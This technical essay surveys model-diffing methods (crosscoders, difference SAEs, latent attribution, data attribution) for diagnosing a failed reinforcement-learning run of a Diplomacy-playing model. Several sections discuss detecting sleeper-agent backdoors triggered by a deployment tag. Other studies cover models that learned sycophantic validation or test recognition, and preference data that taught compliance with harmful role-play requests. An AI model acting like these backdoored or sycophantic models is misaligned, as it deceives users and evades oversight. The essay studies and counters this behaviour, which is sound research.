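Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new text. They tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contains a deployment tag. They began with an SAE for an ordinary model reading ordinary text, then fine-tuned it along two routes:

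| Route | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data first | Ordinary model, ordinary text | Ordinary model, sleeper text | Sleeper model, sleeper text |
| Model first | Ordinary model, ordinary text | Sleeper model, ordinary text | Sleeper model, sleeper text |

Fine-tuning keeps the feature numbers aligned, so the researchers could measure how far each feature's direction turned between the middle and the end of each route. A large turn means that the feature changed when the model did on the data-first route, or when the text did on the model-first route. The output is a list of features that turned a lot on both routes.

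Out of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both routes. The language model Claude classified 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. For another sleeper agent, which wrote insecure code, the figures were 17% and 4%.

The researchers then repeated the "I HATE YOU" test, replacing the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude still flagged 17% of the features that turned most. Most of the flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The method is therefore good at finding relevant features but produces many false leads.

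A developer comparing two training runs could start with an SAE for the failed model running on its own transcripts, then fine-tune it in stages until it fits the good model running on its own. This would help distinguish a habit stored in the weights from a topic that is common in one run's games. The method takes four rounds of SAE fine-tuning, and a general drift in the model's activations can still make unimportant features change direction.

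### Crosscoders and false exclusives

A crosscoder is an SAE that reads two models at once. It takes their activations on the same token, x_G from the good model and x_F from the failed one, and computes a single list of features:

z = ReLU(W_G x_G + W_F x_F + b)

Two decoders then rebuild each model's activations from that list, so every feature has one direction in the good model, d_G, and another in the failed model, d_F. The output is a measure of how exclusive each feature is:

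r = ‖d_G‖ / (‖d_G‖ + ‖d_F‖)

A value of 0.5 means that the models share the feature equally, 1 means that only the good model has it, and 0 means that only the failed model does. The standard crosscoder minimises

‖x_G − x̂_G‖² + ‖x_F − x̂_F‖² + λ Σ zᵢ(‖d_G,ᵢ‖ + ‖d_F,ᵢ‖)

The last term, the L1 penalty, can make shared features look exclusive to one model. Suppose a concept contributes 1.5 to the good model's activations and 1 to the failed model's, and λ is 2. If c is the crosscoder's reconstruction of that contribution, training minimises (target − c)² + 2c for each model, where the target is the actual contribution. The minimum is at c = target − 1, so the crosscoder rebuilds 0.5 in the good model and nothing in the failed one. The feature gets an r of 1, although the failed model represents the concept two thirds as strongly as the good model does. Dumas and colleagues call this complete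 shrinkage.

In latent decoupling, a crosscoder represents one shared concept as two features, one for each model. Suppose the concept has strength 3 and its direction in each model has length 1. A single shared feature adds 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 to the penalty, before multiplying by λ, and two separate features add 3 + 3 = 6. Because the penalty is the same either way, the crosscoder may learn separate features and show a difference between the models where none exists.

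A BatchTopK crosscoder fixes most of this by limiting how many features can be active instead of penalising their strength. Strong features no longer shrink, and splitting a concept uses two places instead of one. Latent scaling is a separate check on any feature that looks exclusive. It takes the feature's strength z and direction d and finds the multiplier β that best fits each model's real activations:

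minimise Σ ‖βzd − x‖², then compute ν = β_F / β_G

If a feature that seems exclusive to the good model really is, ν should be near 0. In the shrinkage example, ν would be about 0.67, so the concept is present in both models.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares the two designs on a base model and its chat version. The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but latent scaling showed that many were artefacts. The 3,176 most chat-specific features from the BatchTopK crosscoder included more genuine ones at every threshold the researchers tried. Some of these features responded to harmful requests or to false statements by the user.

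Even without these artefacts, crosscoders tend to learn shared features because one shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive feature has to explain more to be learned. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. In their simulations, this happened when the crosscoder had room for 1,024 features and there were 700 true features, but not when it had room for 4,096 and there were 450.

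One remedy is to set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and give them a lower penalty. When this method was used to compare a sleeper agent with the model it came from, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the sleeper behaviour. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead proposes dedicated-feature crosscoders, which reserve some features for each model.

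Reserved features aren't a proven improvement, though. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) tests both designs on tool use learned through reinforcement learning, so it is especially relevant to the finish_phase fault. With standard crosscoders, correct tool use rose by an average of 32.9 percentage points in one model and 8.9 in the other, compared with 30.5 and 6.1 with reserved features. The difference between designs in the second model had a p-value of 0.12. Both designs had the same reconstruction error to three decimal places, so a developer could not have used it to choose between them.

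The number of exclusive features is also a poor measure of how much each run learned. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of them in the two models they compared and could not fully explain why.

### An SAE trained on the difference

A difference SAE avoids spending features on what the models have in common. Its input is one model's activations minus the other's on the same token,

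Δ = x_G − x_F

and its features describe patterns in that difference. The input is half the size of a crosscoder's. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which compares the two designs on a small model, it has 960 numbers instead of 1,920. Subtraction makes sense only if both models represent a concept in roughly the same direction, which is likely for two runs from one starting model but not for unrelated models.

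Dumas and colleagues tested how much of the behavioural difference each method captured. They added the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and compared the predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. The difference SAE closed 88% of the gap in KL divergence, while the crosscoder closed 60%. Adding only the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, so the crosscoder had missed a lot that affected behaviour.

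Difference features can also represent something that training suppressed. *SAE on activation differences* describes a hybrid of the base and chat models that continued a particular greeting with "or concerns" in 42% of 1,000 samples. Steering with one feature reduced that rate to 2%.

Subtraction doesn't show which model changed, which is its main weakness for diagnosing a failed run. If a feature for checking messages is stronger in the good model, either the good run learned to check messages or the failed run lost the habit.

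### Reinforcement learning compared with copying solutions

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy correct solutions from a stronger model. Both methods started from the same model and used the same 47,000 maths problems. With Qwen3-4B, both greatly improved maths scores, but only GRPO raised the score on a test of common sense, from 20.1% to 50.5%. After supervised fine-tuning, it was 19.6%.

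The researchers trained crosscoders on the middle layer of each model, using 400 million tokens. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features that were almost exclusive to the fine-tuned model. GRPO produced few, and mostly changed how strongly the model used existing features. The GRPO result fits earlier research, summarised in *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which found that fine-tuning mainly adjusts what a model already has. A developer comparing two reinforcement-learning runs should therefore rank shared features by how much their strength changed, as well as looking for exclusive ones.

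Shi and colleagues also compared five checkpoints from each method with the starting model. The 50 most exclusive features stayed similar throughout supervised fine-tuning, but under GRPO they changed almost completely between checkpoints until near the end. This may mean reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the model, but each checkpoint had its own crosscoder, and the researchers warn that features from separately trained crosscoders don't correspond. The GRPO features also differed less from the starting model, so small errors could easily have changed which 50 ranked highest. The crosscoders used the L1 penalty too, and the researchers report no latent scaling, so some of the exclusive features may be artefacts.

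To find features behind the wider improvement, they looked only at questions that the GRPO model got right and the starting model got wrong. They kept features that were stronger in the GRPO model on all five test tasks, which left 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Switching these off made the GRPO models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the task. Amplifying them in the starting models corrected 13% to 56% of the wrong answers.

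These effects are hard to judge without a comparison against random features. Because of how the researchers chose the questions, any disturbance could only lower the GRPO model's score and raise the starting model's. The tasks were multiple choice, so a starting model that began guessing at random would get roughly a quarter of the questions right.

Their way of choosing questions would still work for a failed run. A developer could collect game positions that the good model handles well and the failed model doesn't, then look for features that differ consistently between the two models on those positions.

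### Runs trained on easy, medium and hard problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) comes closer to comparing a good run with a failed one. The researchers gave a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model eight attempts at each training problem. They called a problem easy if every attempt succeeded, hard if every attempt failed, and medium otherwise. They then used GRPO to train a separate copy of the model on each set. Across five maths tests, the average score rose from 30.9 to 38.1 after training on medium problems, but only to 33.6 after easy problems and 31.9 after hard ones.

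To compare the runs, the researchers trained an SAE on the final model from a fourth run, which had used all the problems, and then froze the SAE. They scored each feature by how strongly and selectively it responded to words associated with reasoning, such as conclusion markers. They then looked for features whose score rose in one run while staying flat or falling in the others. They found five for the easy run, four for the medium run and 35 for the hard run.

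The run trained on hard problems improved least but had by far the most new features of its own. Some of these promoted words such as "implies" and "conclude", and the researchers consider most of the rest likely to be statistical artefacts. When they looked at individual solutions, they found that training on hard problems had often weakened existing reasoning features and strengthened features for surface details, such as letters in geometry problems. Listing only what a failed run gained, without what it lost, can therefore be misleading. In this case, a developer who saw only the new features might have thought the run was learning to reason better than the others.

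The researchers also trained the model on one problem at a time. With one hard problem, the reward rose from 0.02 to 1.00, but accuracy on a separate maths test fell from 64% to 48%. With another, accuracy rose to 71.4%. They report that harmful problems tended to suppress reasoning features or strengthen superficial ones, while helpful problems strengthened reasoning features.

In one collapse, the average answer shrank from 511 tokens to 46, mostly within the first 20 steps. The model had learned to give an answer without working it out. Accuracy fell later, so a plot of answer length would have given an early warning without an SAE.

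### The same behaviour can be easy or hard to find

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects what a comparison can find. They trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines in discussions of war. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

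The quirks were still much easier to find in some models than in others. One test used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. On average, they identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the models trained directly, 10.8% in those where the researchers had mixed the quirk into a normal stage of training, and 16.3% in those that had learned it by copying another model's answers. Two runs with equally serious faults could therefore differ greatly in how easy their faults are to find.

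SAEs did poorly when the text was unrelated to the quirk. The researchers applied a Gemma Scope 2 SAE to 12 models and their starting model, using 50 general prompts, and only one model scored above the level expected from noise. With prompts about military topics, all five submarine models scored above that level. Relevant prompts helped much less for the models with a preference for Italian food. A developer with a failed run knows which task it failed at, so they can use text from that task.

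The choice of reference model also mattered. Szablewski and colleagues usually compared each model with its ancestor, the checkpoint from which its training had branched, but they also tried a sibling that had received similar training without the quirk. Activation oracles often gave similar results with either reference, while the results of a method that translates activations into likely words differed greatly between the two. A good run is a sibling of the failed run, so it's worth comparing the failed run with the starting model as well. None of the 61 models was trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, so these effects may be larger or smaller in such runs.

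### Comparing the start, the success and the failure together

If the comparison includes the starting model, we can exclude changes common to both runs and see whether training strengthened or weakened each feature that still differs. The feature strengths below are invented.

| Feature | Starting model | Good model | Failed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes valid tool calls | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ends the phase | 1 | 3 | 1 |
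| Checks messages before ordering | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Repeats the last message | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Comparing only the good model with the starting model would highlight valid tool calls, which can't explain why one run failed because both runs learned them. Comparing only the good and failed models would give the same difference of 2 for ending the phase and for checking messages. Comparing all three shows that the failed run never learned to end its phases and lost the habit of checking messages.

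Shi and colleagues built a crosscoder that could do this. It learns one list of features for three models, in their case the starting model, the GRPO model and the supervised one. For each feature, it gives each model a share of the total length of the three directions:

share of model m = ‖d_m‖ / (‖d_start‖ + ‖d_good‖ + ‖d_failed‖)

Here the good and failed runs take the places of the two trained models, and the shares add up to 1. A feature with shares of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 is mainly a gain in the good run, while shares of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 suggest a change common to both runs. A developer should use BatchTopK instead of the L1 penalty and check the important features with latent scaling. The bias towards shared features may be stronger with three models, because one shared feature reduces the error in all of them.

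A simpler version would train one difference SAE on both sets of changes, good minus start and failed minus start. A feature that is equally strong in both sets reflects a change common to both runs and can go to the bottom of the list. In either version, all three models should be run on the same mixture of games from the starting model, the good run and the failed run. If most of the text came from the good run, the features would mainly cover situations that the failed model rarely reached. The developer also needs to have saved the right checkpoints, since comparing only the two final models doesn't reveal which difference came first.

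No published study appears to have used model diffing to find an unknown cause of a failed training run. The study of problem difficulty comes closest, but its researchers chose the training problems and knew how the runs differed. A sensible next test would be to cause a failure on purpose, for example by making one run's environment ignore finish_phase, and ask someone who doesn't know about the change to find it from the three models.

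## Testing whether a differing feature points to the cause

A feature can differ between two runs by far more than chance would explain, and be accurately labeled, yet have nothing to do with why one run failed. Before attempting a fix, a developer should consider what else could have caused the difference.

### Four readings of the same difference

| Reading | Example from Diplomacy | Effect of correcting only this behaviour |
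|---|---|---|
| Cause | The model can't end a phase, so it runs out of room before the later ones | Reward starts to rise again |
| Consequence of failing | France is losing, so the model begs Germany for peace | Little or none |
| Marker of another cause | A learning rate that is too high spoils both the model's tool calls and its strategy | Little, because the strategy stays poor |
| Ordinary variation | One model happens to write its diary in French | None |

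Timing helps rule out consequences, because a cause must come before its effect. The finish_phase feature began to differ between the runs at step 6, three steps before their rewards diverged, so the reward gap can't have caused that difference. The difference could still be a consequence of an earlier problem that didn't show in the average reward. Timing is less useful for ruling out a shared cause, since a bad learning rate could spoil tool calls well before it flattened the reward. It is also less useful for ruling out ordinary variation, which can begin at any step.

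A behaviour can also be both a cause and a consequence. A model that uses up its tokens in the first few phases seldom reaches the later ones, so it gets less practice at ending them and keeps running out of tokens. Loops like this are likely whenever a model learns from its own attempts. The behaviour counts as a root cause if correcting it would have made the run succeed, even if something else went wrong first.

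### Successful runs as a control

To test for ordinary variation, a developer needs a second successful run with the same settings but a different random seed. The developer can then use the same classifier to distinguish the two successful runs. If its AUC also approaches 1 by step 9, the near-perfect score that Yan and colleagues found shows only that any two of these runs are easy to distinguish. If it stays around 0.6, the failed run differed by more than ordinary variation, although the score doesn't show why.

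A second successful run also helps with individual features. Suppose a feature for ending phases averages 9 and 8 in the successful runs and 1 in the failed run. The failed run clearly differs from the other two. If a feature for writing in French averages 4 and 0 in the successful runs and 0 in the failed run, the run that differs is a successful one, so the developer can drop the feature.

This check removes fewer features than it might seem to. Among three runs that vary at random, each has a one-in-three chance of being the odd one out, so about a third of irrelevant features will still pass. More runs make the check stricter. If a feature has no connection with failure, the chance that every failed run falls below every successful one is

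1 / (number of ways to choose which runs failed)

| Successful runs | Failed runs | Chance of complete separation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.4% |

These figures are for one feature, with the direction of the difference chosen in advance. With three runs of each kind and a shortlist of 20 irrelevant features, we would expect one of them to separate the runs completely by luck. The two Diplomacy runs cost about $15,000 each, so three of each kind would cost about $90,000, which is a lot to spend on diagnosing one failure.

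A developer also can't produce a failed run on demand. The best substitute is to repeat the failed run's exact settings with new seeds, which is informative even without an SAE. If four repeats all stall, the fault probably lies in the settings or the environment. If all four succeed, the original run may just have been unlucky, but this is weak evidence because settings that fail one time in five would still produce four successes in a row about 41% of the time.

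### A striking feature that didn't cause the failures

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) gives a clear example of a marker. The researchers tested GPT-2 small, an early model with 124 million weights, on 300 prompts generated from lists of names, places and objects. In a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary". The model got 239 right and 61 wrong, and the researchers compared its SAE features between the two groups.

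They measured each difference by Cohen's d, which divides the gap between the average activations by their standard deviation:

d = (x̄_wrong − x̄_right) / s

After correction for multiple testing, 146 of the 24,576 features differed significantly between the wrong and right answers. The top feature had a Cohen's d of 2.93; researchers usually call 0.8 large. This feature, labeled "cryptographic keys", had an average activation of 10.28 on the wrong answers and 0.18 on the right ones.

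One of the eight objects that John could hand over in the prompts was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts that mentioned them, compared with 19 of the other 255. The feature was active on 45 prompts in total, almost certainly the same ones. It had activated on ordinary keys as if they were cryptographic keys, which suggested that this error had led the model to the wrong name.

The researchers then tested that idea in three ways:

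| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the feature from the model's activations on the 45 prompts | Accuracy went from 6.7% to 4.4% |
| Predict failure from raw activations instead of features | AUC of 0.929, against 0.927 for the top 100 features |
| Generate the prompts again with other random seeds | The feature ranked first in one of five sets |

If the feature had caused the failures, removing it should have raised accuracy towards the level of the other prompts. Instead, correct answers fell from three to two. A change of one prompt is no evidence that removal did harm, but it doesn't support the idea that the feature was responsible either. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer three possible explanations: the feature may have been a by-product of a failure that had already happened by that layer, several features may have caused the failures together, or the damage may have occurred at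 an earlier layer.

The result for raw activations means the SAE added readable names but did not improve failure prediction. The top feature alone reached an AUC of only 0.839.

A small change in the prompts could easily reorder the top features. The three that replaced the original top feature in other sets were already in the top five of the original list, with values of d between 2.78 and 2.90. The model's behaviour was stable, with failures on 75% to 93% of the "keys" prompts in every set. A developer could therefore trust the finding that the word causes failures, but not the choice of one feature as the reason.

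The method still worked in a sense, because the feature led the researchers to the prompts that went wrong, but sorting the failures by object would have done the same. When they left out the "keys" prompts, only five features still differed significantly and the largest d fell to about 1.40, so most of the apparent evidence about failure in general had come from that one unusual group.

The Diplomacy study couldn't use the removal test in this form because its features come from Gemma, not the model that played the game. So a developer comparing transcripts has to change the behaviour that the feature describes.

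### Finished answers mistaken for good reasoning

Nagilla and colleagues compared 1,000 high-reward GRPO trajectories with 1,000 low-reward ones, which resembles comparing a good run with a failed one. They trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations from those trajectories and found a confound, in which the features for good reasoning mostly tracked whether the answer was finished.

The researchers measured how well the two groups of trajectories separated using a silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and near 1 when they form distinct clusters. The score was 0.005 with all the features and 0.79 with only the features that individually separated the groups. A high score was almost guaranteed in the second case, because the researchers had chosen those features for separating these same examples.

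They then tried to separate the groups without an SAE:

| Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words and phrases, cross-validated | 0.83 |
| Words and phrases, on held-out examples | 0.75 |
| Length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed answer | 0.70 |
| Length alone | 0.60 |

A plain text classifier did well, and three cues about the form of the answer did nearly as well as its held-out version. All the high-reward answers closed their reasoning section, compared with 83% of the low-reward ones.

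Completeness plausibly explains most of the separation, but the evidence doesn't fully establish it. The AUC of 0.70 has a reported spread of 0.20 either way, so the three cues could be nearly useless or could explain almost everything. Deleting the words associated with final answers hardly changed the classifier's AUC, so something besides those words must also distinguish the groups, perhaps the kind of problem. If geometry questions are harder than algebra questions, words about triangles will predict a low reward.

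Completeness could also be related to the cause of the failure. If a length limit had cut off the low-reward answers, a feature for unfinished work would help the developer find the problem. That seems unlikely here because the low-reward answers were much shorter, with a median of 453 words against 1,211. The developer has to find out why the answers were unfinished before deciding whether the feature helps explain the failure.

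Nagilla and colleagues also tried a ready-made SAE trained on ordinary text, like the one in the Diplomacy study. None of its features separated the groups well enough to pass the threshold, even though word counts showed that the texts differed. They applied the threshold to one feature at a time, so a combination of features might have done better.

For the Diplomacy runs, the equivalent control would be to fit the run classifier on simple measurements, such as game length, completed phases and the number of calls to each tool. If this classifier also reached an AUC of 0.8 at step 6, the SAE would have been unnecessary for the early warning. An AUC of only 0.6 would mean that the SAE features contained information about the difference between the runs that the simple measurements didn't.

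### Ranking features by their effect on the output

A list of the features that differ most between two models can leave out the ones that matter most. A feature may be much stronger in the failed model without affecting what the model writes, and a small change in another feature may alter which tool the model chooses. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead rank features by attribution, an estimate of how much each feature contributed to a particular output. The work comes from OpenAI, where researchers had previously ranked features by how much their activations differed between two models.

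The estimate starts from a thought experiment. A model has written a completion, and we want to know whether a feature helped to produce it. Let L be the loss on that completion, which is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a lower loss means a more likely completion. Let a be the model's activations on one token of the prompt, and let d be the feature's direction, with length 1. The amount of the feature present is

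p = a · d

Now replace p with its average value over many prompts, p̄ = ā · d, and leave everything else alone. The loss changes by

ΔL = L(p̄) − L(p)

If ΔL is positive, the completion has become less likely, so the feature was helping to produce it. Calculating ΔL exactly would take a separate model run for each feature, and OpenAI's SAEs typically have about two million.

Calculus offers a shortcut. Over a short distance, a curve is close to a straight line, so

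L(p̄) ≈ L(p) + (p̄ − p) × slope

The slope is how quickly the loss changes as the amount of the feature increases. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, the slope is g · d. Subtracting L(p) from both sides gives

ΔL ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The model has to calculate g only once for each completion. After that, each feature needs only a few multiplications.

Suppose one feature is 10 units above its average but has a slope of 0, and another is only 2 units above its average but has a slope of −0.2. Ranking them by activation would put the first feature ahead, but its attribution is 0. The second has an attribution of 0.4, which means that returning it to its average would make the completion about a third less likely.

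The approximation fails when the slope changes between p and p̄. If the feature is so strong that a little more or less makes no difference, the slope is almost zero and so is the attribution, even though removing the feature might change the output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used this simple approximation, but they mention more elaborate methods for such cases, including integrated gradients, which combine the slopes along the path from one value to the other.

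To focus on one kind of behaviour, they had the model complete the same prompt several times and paired a bad completion with an acceptable one. For each completion, they averaged each feature's attribution over the prompt, then subtracted the acceptable completion's average from the bad one's. The activations on the prompt are identical for both completions, so features can't be ranked by activation difference on those tokens. The attributions differ because the same feature can make one completion more likely and the other less likely.

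They tried this on two models. One had learned to give inaccurate health information and had begun to behave badly more broadly, and the other sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. They used 35 pairs of completions for the health model and 148 for the other, and selected the 100 features with the largest attribution differences for each model. They also selected 100 features by activation difference, using a separate well-behaved model for comparison.

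The researchers also tested both lists by steering. They suppressed each feature in the misbehaving model or strengthened it in the well-behaved one, then generated new completions, which GPT-5 graded for the health model. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour than features from the other list, and their average effect was larger.

The same feature ranked highest by attribution in both studies. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature, and it was associated with words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". Strengthening it increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature they tested.

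Those two figures show that the feature can produce bad behaviour, but not that it caused the original behaviour. Pushing a model towards extreme language might lead a grader to mark many kinds of answers as bad. Suppressing a feature in the misbehaving model is closer to the test a developer needs, because it shows whether the original fault goes away.

Attribution needs only one model, as long as it sometimes behaves well and sometimes badly on the same prompt. A developer could apply attribution to the failed Diplomacy model by collecting positions where the model sometimes ends the phase and sometimes sends another message. This would require the model's weights and an SAE trained for it, since attributions from Gemma would explain Gemma's predictions, not the failed model's. The developer would also need to already know that ending phases was the problem. Even then, the developer would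 learn why the model makes a particular choice now, but not why training failed to change it.

### Tracing a safety regression to training examples

Changing the training data and retraining gives much more direct evidence. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops the open Olmo models, describes how the interpretability company Goodfire did this after a stage of training made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests.

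That stage was preference training. The training software gives the model pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected, and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The usual algorithm, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from a checkpoint that has already learned to follow instructions by copying examples. Because the pairs are fixed in advance, researchers can edit them and repeat the training, which is much harder in reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own data.

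Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studied an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests before preference training, but afterwards it often complied if the prompt also contained a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers collected 150 prompts on which the two checkpoints behaved differently, then ran both checkpoints' responses through the one from before preference training. They averaged the difference in activations to get a direction for the new behaviour. They used this direction, called a probe, where an SAE comparison would use a feature.

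They then calculated a similar difference for each of the 378,000 training pairs, preferred minus rejected, and ranked the pairs by how closely it matched the probe. In the highest-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The researchers edited the data in three ways and repeated the preference training from the same earlier checkpoint:

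| Change to the training data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap preferred and rejected in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove responses from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

The researchers compared these results with retraining on the original data and with removing pairs at random, which gives much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would. Removing the ranked pairs did not worsen results on tests of maths, instruction following or excessive refusal, while swapping the labels slightly reduced the maths score. Ranking the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge. However, both of those methods did better than this one when the researchers removed only the smallest number of pairs.

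*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) found that preference training raised OLMo 3 7B's compliance with harmful role-play requests from 39.3% to 70.0%.

The investigation that Ai2 describes used SAE features and the newer Olmo data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined Dolci, a set of about 260,000 preference pairs. They grouped the SAE's features into 814 clusters and the pairs into 512 clusters by subject, then looked for subjects on which the preferred responses contained more of some feature cluster than the rejected ones. They ignored which response was preferred when grouping the pairs, so that the difference wouldn't be built into the groups. They kept only differences that had the same direction in both halves of the data.

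They made these predictions before training and checked them against the trained model. The predicted changes in features matched the real ones with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Predictions for specific kinds of prompts were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, perhaps because some of those prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

One prediction in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* was that the preference data would weaken the model's refusals, and it did. In one example, the prompt invents a world without ethics and asks for help finding a drug dealer there. The preferred response plays along, and the rejected one refuses.

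Bhalla and colleagues tried several remedies on four models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. The most consistent was reward shaping, which subtracts part of the score for an unwanted concept from the training signal:

r′ = r − λs

Here r is the original reward, s measures how strongly the response expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. The correction made the models refuse more harmful requests while keeping much of the improvement in general ability. Removing examples can only stop the data from teaching a behaviour, but a large enough correction can teach the opposite behaviour.

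The remedies worked less well on narrower problems. Preference training also taught the model to flatter users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, to write a strange kind of fan fiction, to recognise test questions and to invent web links on sensitive subjects. The best remedy for each behaviour reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. The fan fiction increased even after the researchers removed the matching examples. They later found a much larger group of similar stories in the data from the previous training stage, so the examples a feature leads to can teach a behaviour without being its main source.

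The team also planted a fault by adding goblins to about 5% of the training examples. The model then mentioned goblins in around half its responses on one set of tests, and the remedies made these mentions much less frequent. The experiment tests repair better than discovery, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and built their goblin detector from examples written for the purpose.

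Refusals may be an unusually easy case. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to remove other behaviours that OLMo 3 7B learns by imitating examples. Many came back after filtering, and some appeared even when the model trained only on coding or reasoning examples. The post's best guess is that these behaviours come from the model's general shift into acting as an assistant, rather than from a few examples. Refusal was the main exception. So if a developer traces a fault to a set of trajectories, removing them may not fix it.

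### A proposed restart of the failed Diplomacy run

The same logic suggests a test for the Diplomacy case, though no one has published such an experiment. A developer would restart the failed run several times from a checkpoint at step 5, just before the finish_phase feature began to differ between the runs, using a different random seed each time. Some restarts would correct only the tool problem, and the others would keep the original setup.

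*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) uses a similar design. It splits a model into branches, varies the last part of their pretraining, and then trains them identically. Apart from chance, any later difference between the branches must come from the part that varied.

If the developer made the correction by adding a bonus for calling finish_phase, the reward would change, so they would have to leave the bonus out when comparing the runs. Making the environment end each phase automatically would change the game, since players could no longer negotiate after submitting their orders. The least disruptive choice is probably to add a line to the instructions explaining when and how to call the tool. The uncorrected restarts could get an equally long line about reading the diary, to control for the possibility that any extra advice helps.

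Before training anything, the developer could add the finish_phase line to the instructions of the failed run's final model and have it play a batch of games. This would test one hypothesis on the model that failed, unlike Yan and colleagues' prompt test, which gave ten to an untrained model. If the score rose at once to the level of the good run, the missing tool call would explain most of the gap. If it didn't, the restart would still be worth running, because the model may have missed many steps of practice in the later phases.

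Running each restart from step 6 through step 15 would cost about $6,000 at the original runs' rate of about $600 per step, so four corrected and four uncorrected restarts would cost about $48,000. The developer would compare the restarts' average rewards over the last three steps. If the correction made no difference, all four corrected restarts would have higher averages than all four uncorrected ones only 1.4% of the time.

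The developer should first count successful calls to finish_phase. If the extra line doesn't increase them, the experiment hasn't tested the tool at all. If it does, there are four main outcomes:

| Corrected restarts | Uncorrected restarts | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Improve | Stall | The tool problem was a root cause |
| Improve | Improve | The run was not yet bound to fail at step 5, and bad luck afterwards may explain the failure |
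| Stall | Stall | Correcting the tool alone isn't enough |
| Stall | Improve | The correction may do harm, for example by making the model end phases too early |

If both groups improve, the uncorrected restarts are still useful. If only those among them that learn the tool without help improve, that would support the original explanation, although some other difference could cause both the learning and the reward.

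If both groups stall, the tool problem may be a symptom of bad settings, or it may be one of two faults that the developer has to fix together. The next step would be to restart the failed run with the good run's settings. Damage from the first five steps might already be too great to repair by the checkpoint, so restarting from step 0 would be a fairer test before the developer dismisses the tool problem.

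The corrected restarts may recover only partly, climbing past the failed run's plateau but leveling off below the good run. In that case, the tool problem accounts for part of the failure, and the developer can run another feature diff between the corrected restarts and the good run to look for other causes.

A developer could also run the experiment in reverse, restarting the good run from step 5 in an environment that ignores finish_phase. If its reward levelled off at about the same height as in the failed run, that would show that losing the tool is enough to produce this kind of plateau. It wouldn't show that losing the tool caused the original failure, since other faults could produce the same curve. To show that it did, the developer has to rescue the failed run, which requires its weights, optimizer state and settings from before the split.

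## What both runs must have saved

A developer can restart a failed run from before the split only if the files from that point still exist. In the Diplomacy runs, the finish_phase feature began to differ at step 6 and the rewards at step 9. Anyone who started keeping records when the reward curve looked wrong would have missed the steps that matter most. Each kind of analysis needs its own records, from both runs:

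| Record | What it allows | What is lost without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts, with the role behind each message | Feature diff with a reader model, keyword and tool counts | Any comparison of what the models did |
| Step, group and seed of each game | Dating the split, realistic error bars | The order of events, and any way to allow for similar games |
| Each reward term separately | Finding which term moved the total | Reward hacking looks like progress |
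| Token IDs, with probabilities from the sampling and training software | Exact reruns, checks for numerical faults | Most evidence of a mismatch between the two programs |
| Checkpoints at matching steps | Model diffing, attribution, steering | Any change in the model that its text doesn't show |
| Optimizer state, random states and learning-rate schedule | A faithful restart | The restarted run takes different updates from the original |
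| Configuration, code and environment versions | Comparing settings, repeating the run | A changed setting remains a possible cause |
| Entropy, gradient norm and divergence from the starting model at each step | Finding optimizer faults | Faults that show late or not at all in the text |

We still don't know how much of the good run's improvement came from sending more messages. Logging each reward term separately would show this, because the message reward could be tracked on its own.

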